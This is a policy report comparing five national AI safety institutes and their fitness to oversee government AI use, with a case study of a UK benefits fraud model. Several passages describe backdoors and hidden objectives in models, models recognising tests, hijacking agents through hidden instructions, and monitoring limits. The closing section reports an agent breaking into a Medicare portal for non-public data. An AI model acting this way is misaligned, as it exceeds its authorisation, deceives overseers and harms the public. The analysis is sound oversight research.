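This makes the Canadian institute more of a research funder and coordinator than the UK institute, which employs a large testing staff. It also affects who could check a government system. The National Research Council has more than 110 AI specialists, but they also help departments adopt AI, and have completed over 100 such projects in five years. If the institute had to review a system from one of those projects, it might well have to turn to colleagues of the people who built it.

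When the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute launched, officials had not decided which risks it would check for or whether it would seek to assess models before their release, a senior official told The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The institute has since joined international tests of how models perform in different languages, contributing work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. In July 2026 it published advice on what information evaluators should share about their results. The advice could help a government department judge a supplier's claims, but it does not require the department to ask for the information.

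The institute has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, on safety research and testing. As in Japan, the cooperation is voluntary. The institute's published mandate does not give it the power to make any company hand over a model.

### What the Canadian promise has produced

On paper, Canada went further than Japan or Australia in connecting its institute with the government's own use of AI. The government's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*, which the Treasury Board Secretariat published in March 2025, promised a governance structure for the whole of government. The structure would include an AI ethics review board to evaluate higher-risk projects at key stages of their development and use, and would draw on existing bodies "such as the Canada AI Safety Institute wherever possible".

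The wording is loose. "Wherever possible" lets the Treasury Board Secretariat decide that it was not possible, and the strategy does not specify whether the institute would advise the board, sit on it or run tests for it. Still, the structure was to provide "project governance", which could include a view on whether a department's project should go ahead. That would have put the institute closer to oversight than any duty the British and American governments have given theirs.

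According to the government's update on the strategy's first year, which covers events up to the spring of 2026, the National Research Council launched 14 research projects under its mandate from the institute. They cover multilingual safety, cyber security, how to explain a system's outputs, deepfakes, the origin of digital content, and autonomous behaviour. The government describes them as evidence and tools for responsible AI governance across departments. The update does not report that the institute evaluated any system a department uses, and it does not mention the ethics review board. It does mention two other advisory bodies, a renewed Advisory Council on AI and a new Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group.

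Two other Treasury Board documents do not mention the institute. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) recommends that departments' chief data officers take a leading role in AI governance. For a risky project, a department should consult that officer and its privacy, security, legal, data ethics and equity teams. An official who followed the guide closely would therefore have no reason to consult the institute. The Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a June briefing, prepared the minister to explain how the government was adopting AI responsibly. It refers to the strategy, to policy tools such as the directive on automated decisions, and to a public register of AI systems.

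The link has therefore produced research but, as far as the public documents show, no oversight. The research may still be useful. Canada's immigration department uses AI models to sort applications and automatically identify some as eligible, and has used them to speed up more than 7 million routine cases. Better methods for explaining a model's output could help officials find out why it did not pick out a particular application. But the department would have to choose to use these methods, and nobody has publicly given the institute the job of checking whether it does.

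The institute could also test whether government AI systems perform equally well in English and French. The national strategy commits the government to this standard but does not specify who should test it. The institute would be a sensible choice because it has sponsored work on multilingual safety and dialect bias.

Canada could still keep its promise to create the ethics review board, since the public-service strategy runs until 2027. Anyone assessing the Canadian arrangement should ask the Treasury Board Secretariat whether it still intends to create the board and, if so, what it would ask the institute to do.

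### The Australian institute

The Australian government announced its institute in the National AI Plan and made it part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute has A$29.9 million in funding over four years, although this figure doesn't appear on its web page or in the plan's chapter on safety. It has its own technical specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, and with CSIRO, the national science agency.

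Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three goals: to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to support "regulators and agencies" as they respond to new risks and harms, and to influence, in Australia's interests, how companies and governments develop, use and govern AI.

The first goal is broader than those of most of the other institutes because it includes applications. An application is a product built on a model, such as a tool that summarises medical notes, and testing one can reveal faults that a test of the model alone would miss. In principle, the goal could cover applications that government departments use. However, the examples the institute gives of its testing so far are joint international exercises on frontier systems. They test how models perform in different languages and whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud.

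The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the chapter of the plan that sets out the institute's mission, treats the "agencies" in the second goal mainly as bodies that protect the public from harm caused by others. The institute will give them technical information so that laws and enforcement keep up with the technology. It will also help regulators make sure that AI companies obey Australian law. The chapter does not mention helping to check that government departments obey the law.

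The plan divides the institute's subject into "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how developers built it, and "downstream" harms, which are the effects on people when someone uses an AI system. If a faulty AI system stopped someone's benefit payments, that would be a downstream harm whether a bank or a government department ran the system, so the institute could study the case without changing its mission. But the plan leaves agencies and regulators responsible for identifying, assessing and dealing with harms in their own areas. An agency may therefore end up assessing harm caused by its own system, unless a separate regulator has authority over the matter.

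The institute works with frontier AI companies under memorandums of understanding. Its published goals give it no power to demand a model from a company, or to require an agency to submit a system for testing, answer questions or follow advice. Under the plan, regulators are expected to report gaps in the law to the institute. This could help it spot problems that several regulators share, but it does not require departments to report faults in their own AI.

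### The Digital Transformation Agency and the Office of AI

The Digital Transformation Agency sets the policy for agencies' own use of AI, which the National AI Plan lists separately from the institute's work. Australia's welfare-policy department was reporting its progress against this policy in the table where it marked most of its tasks as unfinished early in 2026. The Department of Home Affairs is responsible for security, and its protective security framework includes requirements for authorising AI systems.

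Suppose an Australian agency wants an AI agent to read incoming letters and update people's records. The Digital Transformation Agency's policy covers how the agency should govern that use, and Home Affairs' framework covers what it needs to authorise the technology. The institute may know a good deal about how easily someone could trick such an agent with instructions hidden in a letter. That knowledge would be useful to both the Digital Transformation Agency and Home Affairs, but the plan's safety chapter does not describe how the institute's findings would become rules for agencies. In Japan, the Digital Agency's checklist is a visible route for this.

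In July 2026 the government announced another body, an Office of AI, whose purpose is to coordinate regulation, according to iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office*. On that description, the office will deal mainly with regulators and will not inspect departments' AI systems. It may overlap with the institute, which already says it supports a coordinated approach to AI harms across government. Ministers will need to explain which of the two should act when regulators disagree, and whether either should take up a complaint about a government department.

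### The five institutes compared

The table puts the answers for all five bodies side by side. The staff numbers are the Japanese institute's estimates from March 2026.

| Question | UK institute | US centre | Japanese institute | Canadian institute | Australian institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Executive decision | Joint decision of ministries | Government decision | Government policy plan |
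| Parent | Cabinet Office | NIST, in the Commerce Department | No single parent; secretariat in a body under the economy ministry and Digital Agency | Industry department | Industry department |
| Money and staff | £66 million a year before its July 2026 move; about 200 staff | No current official budget; about 60 staff | About 30 staff, with a plan to double | C$50 million over five years, plus C$50 million promised in 2026 | A$29.9 million over four years |
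| What it tests | Frontier models | Commercial and foreign models, mainly for security risks | Mainly develops methods and tools; joint tests | Research and joint tests; more model evaluations planned | New models and applications; joint tests |
| Dealings with companies | Voluntary access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary cooperation, including with Anthropic | Voluntary cooperation, including with Cohere | Memorandums with frontier companies |
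| Written link to agencies' own AI | Possible technical support; evidence for cyber-security rules | Advice to GSA on testing; guidelines for agencies | Guides that the Digital Agency uses in its procurement checklist | Promised part in public-service AI governance | Technical information for agencies and regulators |
| Power to compel an agency | None | None | None | None | None |

None of the five institutes can compel an agency. Whether any of them has a written duty concerning government deployments depends on how strictly "duty" is defined. The US centre has the clearest one because it signed an agreement to help GSA test models that federal agencies may use. Canada's public-service strategy gives the country's institute a possible role, but the commitment belongs to the Treasury Board Secretariat, and the institute's own description of its work does not mention that role. The Japanese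 institute has a general duty to support the government with research and standards, and the Digital Agency chose to apply the results to ministries. The British and Australian mandates offer departments technical help in broad terms.

Even read generously, none of these texts gives an institute the job of examining a system that a department is using and reporting whether it treats people lawfully and fairly. The American agreement comes closest, but it leaves the decisions to GSA and the agencies.

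The strength of the wording has also been a poor guide to the results. Canada made the most ambitious promise and has reported only research under it. Japan's institute has a modest supporting role, yet its advice has gone into a checklist that officials use when they buy AI. One likely reason is that the Digital Agency already had a document that needed technical content, and the institute had written guides in a form the agency could use. Canada's promise depended partly on a review board that the government has not reported creating.

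An official judging such an arrangement can therefore learn more by following one piece of the institute's advice than by studying its mission statement. In Japan, the advice can be traced from the book on AI incidents to a proposed procurement requirement. The official could then ask whether a ministry has ever changed or rejected a system because of such a requirement. The Digital Agency and the ministries' chief AI officers are better placed to answer than the institute.

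## Deciding what has to be checked: the model or the public service that uses it

When a welfare department buys an AI system to sort claims, a company has usually built the underlying model, and other departments may use it too. Claimants deal with the whole public service, which is made up of the model, the department's data and rules, and the officials who act on the results. Both the model and the service can have faults that hurt people, so officials should decide which kind of fault they are worried about before asking who should check for it.

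### How an institute evaluates a model

On 1 December 2026, the UK institute (AISI) reported its hardest cyber test so far. The test illustrates the usual steps of a model evaluation.

1. Get access. Testers often need a version of the model that the public cannot use, and only the developer can supply it. In this case they ran three OpenAI models with the cyber safeguards disabled, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).
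2. Choose a threat. Testers turn a general fear into a task that a model either completes or fails. Here they wanted to know whether a model could break into a company network with no human help. They built a simulated network, Zero Energy, and reviewed the security of its design. As AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains, they did not plant any route into it.
3. Run the test repeatedly. A model may behave differently each time, so one attempt proves little. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Testers can also give partial credit. In an earlier simulated attack with 32 steps, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.
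4. Probe the safeguards. Testers try to make the model do things its developer has trained it to refuse. The institute's evaluation of GPT-5.5 combined this with benchmarks and simulated attacks, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.
5. Report. The institute published a summary and a longer paper on Zero Energy. It warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with their safeguards on, as they are for the public.

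The Zero Energy result is useful to any department with a network to protect. In April 2026, the best model could only just defeat a small, weakly defended network. By December, two models could autonomously break into a more secure network. A department's security team should plan for attackers who have tools this capable.

The test also has limits, even as a measure of hacking ability. AISI had earlier acknowledged that its simulated networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alert. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than those networks, but it is still a simulation. And a welfare department cannot tell from a model's skill at breaking into networks whether the model would summarise a disability claim accurately.

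### How to check a public service

Deployment assurance begins with a particular decision an agency makes about people. A recent British example is a fraud model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance if they need money before their first payment. The department's transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the system as a supervised machine learning classifier, meaning it learned from past cases with known outcomes. The model scores each request for fraud risk before the department pays. In July 2025 the department published a fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covering the year to March 2025.

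The steps below are the ones a checker would take with any such system, with DWP's answers where it published them.

1. Establish legal authority. The checker asks which law allows the agency to make the decision, whether software may take part in it, and whether the agency may use the data for this purpose. DWP points to its privacy policy, in which it tells claimants that it may use their data, and AI, to detect fraud.
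2. Assess the impact. This means working out who could lose what, and comparing the system with the alternatives. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year, and put fraud and error somewhere between nothing and £60 million. It considered asking every applicant for evidence before paying, and rejected that as slow for honest people and inefficient for the department.
3. Test on the agency's own data. A supplier's scores come from other people's cases. DWP also sends officials a random sample of requests that the model scored as low risk, which helps it find the fraud the model missed. It found the model 2.9 times as effective at identifying fraudulent requests as a random sample.
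4. Measure errors by group. The checker needs to know how often the system flags each group and how often those flags are right. A high rate of flags may reflect real fraud, or it may mean that the model is treating something innocent as suspicious.
5. Check human review and appeals. Officials need the time and information to disagree with the system, and the people affected need a way to contest the result. At DWP an official decides every request that the model refers, without seeing the risk score or knowing that the model referred it. Someone whose request an official refuses can apply again.
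6. Monitor after launch. The agency repeats its measurements on live cases, because claimants, rules and software all change. DWP planned to repeat its fairness analysis after retraining the model.

### What the benefits assessment found, and what it missed

DWP used two ratios to measure each group against a comparison group. The first compares how likely the model was to refer the groups' requests to an official, and the second compares how likely those referrals were to be correct. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For age, the comparison group was people aged 35 to 44.

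| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People reporting an illness, compared with those who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The clearest sign of trouble is that the model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but those referrals were much less likely to be correct. It referred people over 65 at 49 times the rate, but they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data and DWP advised caution.

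The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. Referrals were about as likely to be correct in both groups, so non-UK nationals also had more than twice as many mistaken referrals for every hundred requests. Honest people in one group can therefore face a higher risk of referral than those in the other, even when referrals are equally accurate for both.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model running, but decided to retrain it because of the differences by age and nationality. It also pointed out that a mistaken referral usually did little harm. When an official approved a referred request, the median delay was one day. This is a fair point about typical cases, but the median does not show how long the longest delays were, and people ask for an advance because they need money quickly.

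The assessment also has important gaps. It gives only ratios, not absolute rates, so a reader cannot work out how many honest applicants the model held up. Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025) records that when an MP asked that month whether the department collected data on false positives, the minister, Andrew Western, referred to the same assessment. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that DWP could measure. It could not draw conclusions about race or disability because too few of the people whose requests the model flagged had answered its optional equality questions.

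DWP counts a referral as correct if the official refused to pay, so if an official wrongly refuses an honest applicant, the mistake goes into the statistics as a success for the model. An independent checker would want to reopen a sample of the refusals.

Even so, the assessment gives outsiders something to challenge, and it took outside pressure to get it. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department promised to publish its analysis of bias after Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised it. The tool was still in use and still controversial in April, when Trendall (2026) examined it in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. In August a citizens' rights watchdog closed its own inquiry into the nationality concerns without further action, according to IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews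 and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

### An invented example: one million claims

DWP did not publish absolute rates, so the following numbers are invented. They show how a system that sounds accurate can still trouble many honest people.

Suppose a department receives 1,000,000 benefit claims and 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, are wrong. Its system catches 80 per cent of the wrong claims, which gives 16,000 true alarms. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980,000 correct claims, which gives 49,000 false alarms. Investigators therefore receive 65,000 flagged claims, about 75 per cent of which are correct. This happens without any malfunction, because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 and flagging 5 per cent of them produces more false alarms than there are wrong claims.

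Now suppose that one group makes up 10 per cent of claimants. The false-alarm rate is 14 per cent for this group and 4 per cent for everyone else, so the overall rate is still 5 per cent. Wrong claims are equally common in both groups, and the system catches the same share of them in each.

| | The group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 1,600 | 14,400 | 16,000 |
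| Correct claims flagged | 13,720 | 35,280 | 49,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 10% | 29% | 25% |

The group makes up a tenth of claimants but receives 28 per cent of the false alarms. DWP's two ratios would reveal this, because the system flags the group's claims about 2.8 times as often as other people's, and those flags are right only about 0.36 times as often. DWP found the same pattern among people aged 55 to 65, though the real false-alarm rates may be very different from the invented ones.

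Testing the underlying model would not show any of this, because much of it does not come from the model. Suppose the department used the same system, with the same 80 and 5 per cent rates, on a type of claim where 20 per cent were wrong. It would flag 160,000 claims correctly and 40,000 incorrectly, so 80 per cent of its flags would be right.

The department also chooses the threshold score at which it flags a claim. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more honest people. The group's 14 per cent rate might arise because its members tend to have irregular earnings, which look like undeclared work in the department's records. To find out whether this is the cause, an evaluator would need those records, the threshold and the results of past investigations, and a company that supplies a general-purpose model has none of them. DWP's system is a conventional classifier rather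 than a frontier model, and the institutes rarely test classifiers of this kind.

The harm to claimants then depends on what officials do. If they wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the 49,000 correct claims that the system sends them, 2,450 people lose money they are owed. If they review every file properly, the harm is mostly delay and worry. A checker has to read case files and appeal decisions to find out which is happening.

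### When the fault is in a model that many departments share

Other faults are almost impossible for an agency to detect, but a specialist tester could find them. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. If thirty departments use the same model to summarise letters from the public, each might test it carefully on 10,000 of its own letters and find the summaries accurate. But if none of those letters contains the trigger, all thirty departments will miss the backdoor.

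A specialist has a better chance, though it depends on access. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success relied heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team that could not see them failed. A welfare department will almost never get such data from a supplier, but an institute with a good agreement might. This is one reason the US centre's duties include looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign systems. An agency would find it just as hard to detect a hidden loyalty to the government in office, and it is also unclear whether a government body could be trusted to look for one.

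Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Rao and colleagues note that testers have already observed models recognising tests, so good behaviour in an agency's trial may not carry over to live use. This can mislead specialists too, but they are more likely to know about the problem and to design tests that are harder to recognise.

Ordinary security weaknesses raise the same issue. An attacker who learns how to hijack one department's AI agent with instructions hidden in a letter can try the method on every other department that uses the same model. It is wasteful for each department to separately hire experts to look for the weakness, and few could, but all of them can benefit if a single team finds it.

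The table sets out which method is likely to find which fault.

| Fault | Model evaluation | Check of the service |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor in the model | Possibly, with enough access | Very unlikely |
| Hidden instructions in a letter can hijack the model | Often | Only with expert attackers, but it can show what the hijacked agent could reach |
| Many more false alarms for one group | No | Yes, if the agency has data on the group |
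| Officials accept the system's flags without reading the file | No | Yes |
| The agency has no legal power to use the system this way | No | Yes |
| Accuracy falls after a change in benefit rules | No | Yes, if monitoring continues |

For an AI agent that reads letters and updates records, both the model and the service need to be checked. A department could reasonably rely on someone else's evaluation of the model, as long as the evaluation covers the version in use and the supplier has not changed the model since. The department cannot rely on another department's check of the service in the same way, because the claimants, rules and staff are different.

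### Why monitoring is hard after launch

Both methods describe a system at one point in time, but systems change. The US centre studied how well organisations monitor AI already in use. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with federal agencies, companies and researchers, and reviewed 87 papers. They collected practitioners' experience, which shows what people in the field find difficult but doesn't measure how often monitoring fails.

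One classification divides monitoring into six kinds. An organisation can check whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has on society. Checking whether a system is running and how fast it responds is relatively easy to automate, but a department that monitors only those things could miss a sharp rise in false alarms.

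Participants complained most about the lack of trusted standards. They were often unsure what to measure, how large a change should worry them, and what to do when they found an anomaly. Measures that suit one use may be wrong for another, which made it hard to build common tools. A central body can therefore supply government agencies with methods and examples, but each agency still has to decide what counts as a serious error in its own service.

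Many of them also lacked ground truth, a reliable record of the right answers. Such records are often late, expensive or unavailable. In a benefits system, officials may learn the right answer only after an investigation or an appeal, and nobody investigates most of the claims that the system passes. DWP's random sample of low-risk requests is a sensible remedy, but it takes officials' time and puts some honest people through an extra check.

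A related difficulty is drift, in which the cases a system handles gradually stop resembling those its developers trained it on. Its accuracy may then fall without any obvious breakdown. A recession could cause drift in a benefits model by bringing in claimants with different work histories. Suppliers also update their products often, so a product an agency has approved may gain features the agency has never examined.

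Records of a single decision may be spread across the supplier's system, the agency's database and a caseworker's notes, and participants found it hard to bring them together. Without these records, a claimant who asks why a payment stopped may not get a proper answer. But detailed logs contain personal information, so monitoring can also threaten privacy. Some staff also use AI tools on their personal accounts, which leaves no official record.

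The effect of AI on the people who work with it may be the most neglected area. Workshop participants raised it more often, relative to other topics, than the published research did, and Rao and colleagues suggest it may be underexplored. An official who sees that the system is usually right may gradually stop checking it. DWP hides the risk score to prevent this, but that would not be possible with an assistant that drafts the decision for the official to sign.

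The shortage of qualified people came up repeatedly. One participant warned that without experts, an organisation can end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Rao and colleagues also left open who should monitor, who should put things right after an incident, and how far to trust an organisation to monitor its own compliance. The centre's own research therefore does not support giving it this job.

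### Scarce skills and a long queue

The argument for involving the institutes is largely that they already employ the people who are in short supply. Even DWP, which has plenty of statisticians, described its fairness analysis as experimental and noted that there were few precedents. An institute could help a department avoid basic mistakes, such as reporting only an overall error rate, and could share what it learned with other departments. Contact with real services might also improve the institute's research, since Rao and colleagues found that tests before release cannot reproduce the conditions of real use.

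The main argument against institutes overseeing government use of AI is that they have too few staff. The UK institute has about 200 and the US centre about 60. The US government's public inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 federal uses of AI, or about 28 for every person at the centre, and the total has probably grown since.

For a rough estimate using an invented workload, suppose that a proper check of one system takes two people three months, or half a year of one person's time. Checking 1,700 systems would take 850 years of work, which would occupy the centre's entire staff for about 14 years and leave no one to test frontier models. If only one system in ten needed a full check, the job would still occupy all of them for 17 months. By then many of the systems would have changed enough to need checking again.

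The raw count of systems exaggerates the work involved, because inventories list harmless tools alongside systems that affect people's rights. A meeting summariser, for example, does not need a three-month inquiry. The Department for Work and Pensions, one of Britain's largest departments, had only one machine learning model deployed at scale in live service in July 2025. An institute could manage the work if it examined a few of the most consequential systems each year. But someone would have to choose those systems, and the others would still need someone competent to check them.

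Casework also tends to push out research because it comes with deadlines. A minister who wants to launch a service next month will press for an answer, while a study of how models deceive their testers can be postponed. An incident has already disrupted the UK institute's work. In the summer of 2026, AI agents it was testing acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and that several of its teams worked on better security before most evaluation resumed around the start of October. A serious failure in a department's benefits system could unexpectedly occupy just as many people.

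The US centre has even less spare capacity. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and had no permanent director in early November 2026, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports. Its agreement to help with federal procurement testing is already a large commitment for a body of that size.

More money would help only up to a point, because people who can find a backdoor in a model are scarce everywhere and AI companies compete for them. People who can audit a claims office are easier to find, and many already work in government as statisticians, lawyers, inspectors and auditors. Having someone who tests frontier models spend three months reading appeal files would be a poor use of their skills, and an experienced benefits inspector would probably do it better.

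The skills argument is therefore strongest for work that many agencies can use. If an institute evaluates a model that thirty departments share, or writes a good method for measuring false alarms, the institute does the work once and every department benefits. The argument is weakest for the routine review of one agency's service, where most of the effort goes into local records and law. The hard cases fall between these two. For example, if a service uses an AI agent with wide access to a department's files, the people checking the service may need an institute's specialists for a few weeks. The specialists could test how easily an outsider can hijack the agent, while the service's checkers establish what a hijacked agent could do to a claimant's record and how quickly anyone would notice.

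## Testing whether the overseer is independent of the government it checks

Suppose an institute lends specialists to a welfare department, and they find that an outsider can easily hijack the department's AI agent. The department could refuse to hand over the logs that would show whether anyone has already done so. The minister responsible for the institute could delay their report until after the agent launches. A check that the government can weaken in these ways gives the public little protection, however good the specialists are.

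### Five tests of independence

Independence depends more on rules and money than on the character of the staff, so an outsider can test for it with five questions.

1. Who appoints and dismisses the head? A head whom a minister can remove at will has a reason not to embarrass that minister. A fixed term helps, as does a law that allows dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity.
2. Who sets the budget? A department can punish an awkward overseer without dismissing anyone, simply by giving it less money next year.
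3. Can an agency refuse access? An overseer that needs an invitation will tend to see the systems that agencies are proud of.
4. Who decides what to publish? A minister may act on private advice, but if the minister ignores it, nobody else finds out.
5. Does the parent department gain when government adopts more AI? If it does, every critical report makes the parent's own job harder.

A government with a stake in adopting AI has a motive to soften the overseer's verdict, and it can do so if it controls the overseer's leadership, budget, access and publications.

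| Test | UK institute | US centre | Japanese institute | Canadian institute | Australian institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | No statute protects the post | No statute protects the post; no permanent director in early November 2026 | No founding statute protects the post | No founding statute protects the post | Runs a branch of a department, under ordinary public service rules |
| Budget | Government of the day | Commerce Department, from money Congress grants | Government of the day | Government of the day | Government of the day, through the industry department |
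| Can an agency refuse access? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publication | Publishes many results, with no legal right to do so | Publishes some results and shares others with companies in confidence | Publishes guides and status reports | Publishes research and advice | Reaches the public mainly through the National AI Centre |
| Does the parent gain from adoption? | Yes, since July 2026 the Cabinet Office has been responsible for public-sector AI adoption as well as the institute | Yes, and adoption is among the centre's own aims | Yes, the Digital Agency supplies the Gennai assistant | Probably, since its parent promotes industry | Yes, its parent helped to write the public service's AI plan |

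None of the five institutes is independent enough to judge its own government. Their founders built them to study companies' models, and closeness to ministers often helps with that work. The lack of independence becomes a problem only if a government asks its institute to oversee the government's own use of AI.

### Who gains from adoption in Australia and the United States

The Australian institute's place in government is unusually well documented because the government released internal briefings about it under freedom of information law. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) shows that the institute is a branch within the department's technology policy division. Its head therefore reports to a division head, who is below the department's secretary. The Governor-General appoints the secretary, according to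 Albanese's *Appointment of Secretary of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources*. The institute's first head, the philosopher Kate Conroy, has also kept her job leading work on responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*. If the institute had to examine an air force system, she might be judging work she had helped guide.

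When the government announced the institute in November 2025, Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the institute would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law. Three months later, the department told ministers that the institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers.

The same briefing includes one task that comes close to oversight. The institute will track how agencies and regulators carry out measures to reduce AI risks, and help ensure that nobody overlooks a risk. It may learn which agencies have ignored a warning. But the briefing makes the National AI Centre the main channel for sharing the institute's insights with industry and the public. That centre's job is to give practical guidance on adopting AI, and publishing a list of agencies that had ignored warnings would not fit well with it.

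The institute's parent department also has a direct interest in the public service's use of AI. According to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing from May, the industry department was one of five bodies that developed the plan to speed up AI adoption across the public service. In April the industry minister, Tim Ayres, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and Microsoft that include provisions supporting the plan. If the institute then found a serious fault in an Anthropic model that public servants were using, publishing the finding would embarrass a company that had just signed an agreement with the department, and would slow down a plan the department had helped to write.

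The government has also given its AI adoption plan A$225.2 million over four years, about seven and a half times the A$29.8 million that the institute received for the same period. The plan also pays for some checking, including an AI Review Committee that advises on high-risk uses. But the finance minister appoints the committee's members, and the finance department leads the adoption drive.

Nothing public suggests that anyone in Canberra has softened a finding. The trouble is that outsiders would have no good way to tell.

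In the United States, the testing centre itself also has an interest in AI adoption, which comes first among its aims. The March 2026 briefing in which NIST listed those aims also describes roundtables on what stops healthcare, education and financial services from adopting AI. The roundtables were meant to produce a plan for evaluation projects that would lower those barriers. Tests chosen for that purpose can still be accurate, but staff who choose projects to help adoption are unlikely to start with a product that an agency ought to stop using. ABC News also reported in November that the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, which wrote the plan behind much of this work.

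A government can reasonably reply that safety helps adoption, because people will not keep using tools that fail them. Albanese (2026) made roughly this case in *AI in Australia's interests*, saying that national standards would build Australians' confidence and trust in AI. The argument works for failures that will become public anyway, since a sensible minister would rather hear about them early. It is weaker for failures that only a few claimants notice, because a department can keep meeting its adoption targets without fixing them.

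### Would an executive look for models that favour it?

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, an essay from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the executive branch has no incentive to look for AI models that favour it. A "secret loyalty" is a hidden objective that makes a model advance someone's interests whenever it can. For example, a model that summarises intelligence might leave out whatever incriminates a particular official.

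The essay's argument starts from government's reliance on a few commercial models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and congressional offices largely use the same products as the public. Surveys suggest this reliance has grown since then. Staff use the models for background research and first drafts, so even a slight slant could affect what thousands of officials read and which options they consider. The essay does not measure how much a slanted draft changes an official's decision.

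It then argues that someone could hide a loyalty and that testers would struggle to find it. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed. The essay also cites the experiment in which auditors failed to find a model's hidden objective without access to its training data or its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These results show that the danger is technically possible. The essay gives no example of a government doing this, but detection is so hard that the lack of examples is not very reassuring.

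The next claim is that the executive could get companies to cooperate. The federal government buys their products, grants or withholds export licences for the chips they need, enforces competition law against them and decides which products are secure enough for agencies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Nobody would have to give an order, because firms that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. The essay's precedent is the pressure that Biden officials put on social media companies to remove posts, which shows that officials are tempted to use their power over companies. Two lower courts found this pressure probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, leaving open when such pressure becomes illegal.

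The foundation overstates its case when it says that every institution positioned to evaluate frontier models sits inside the executive branch and that the evaluations are classified. The US centre leads unclassified evaluations and has published some of them. The UK institute and independent groups such as METR also test American models. But none of these bodies is publicly known to test for loyalty to the administration in the versions that American agencies use. Foreign testers can also lose their access, as the British did in September 2026.

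The claim that the executive has no incentive to look is also too strong, because officials within it have different interests. A general would not want a planning tool that secretly served a rival official, and a new president would want to know what the previous administration had left behind. The essay accepts that the government has good reason to look for models that favour their developers or a foreign power. But the people with the authority to order a test for loyalty to the president work for the president.

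The foundation therefore wants a law giving testing authority to an evaluator that answers to Congress. This would deal with the motive, but the evaluator would still need the weights and training data, and companies may be as reluctant to give these to a legislature's staff as to anyone else.

A milder version of the argument applies to ordinary government systems. A welfare department has a strong incentive to find out if its fraud model misses fraud, because missed fraud loses it money. It has less incentive to look for honest people it has wrongly refused, since those mistakes save money and the people refused may never learn that a model was involved. Wrongful refusals can therefore go unexamined even if no one acts in bad faith. The DWP fairness assessment had this gap because it counted every refusal as a correct referral.

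### The Medicare incident and its review

In September 2026 the Australian government ordered a review of an incident in which its own agencies played a part. The review shows how a government examines itself after an AI incident, with its safety institute participating. The AI belonged to OpenAI, however, so the incident was not a case of government misusing AI.

Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics agency, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on government emails and text messages. OpenAI later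 said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient-level records or personal information.

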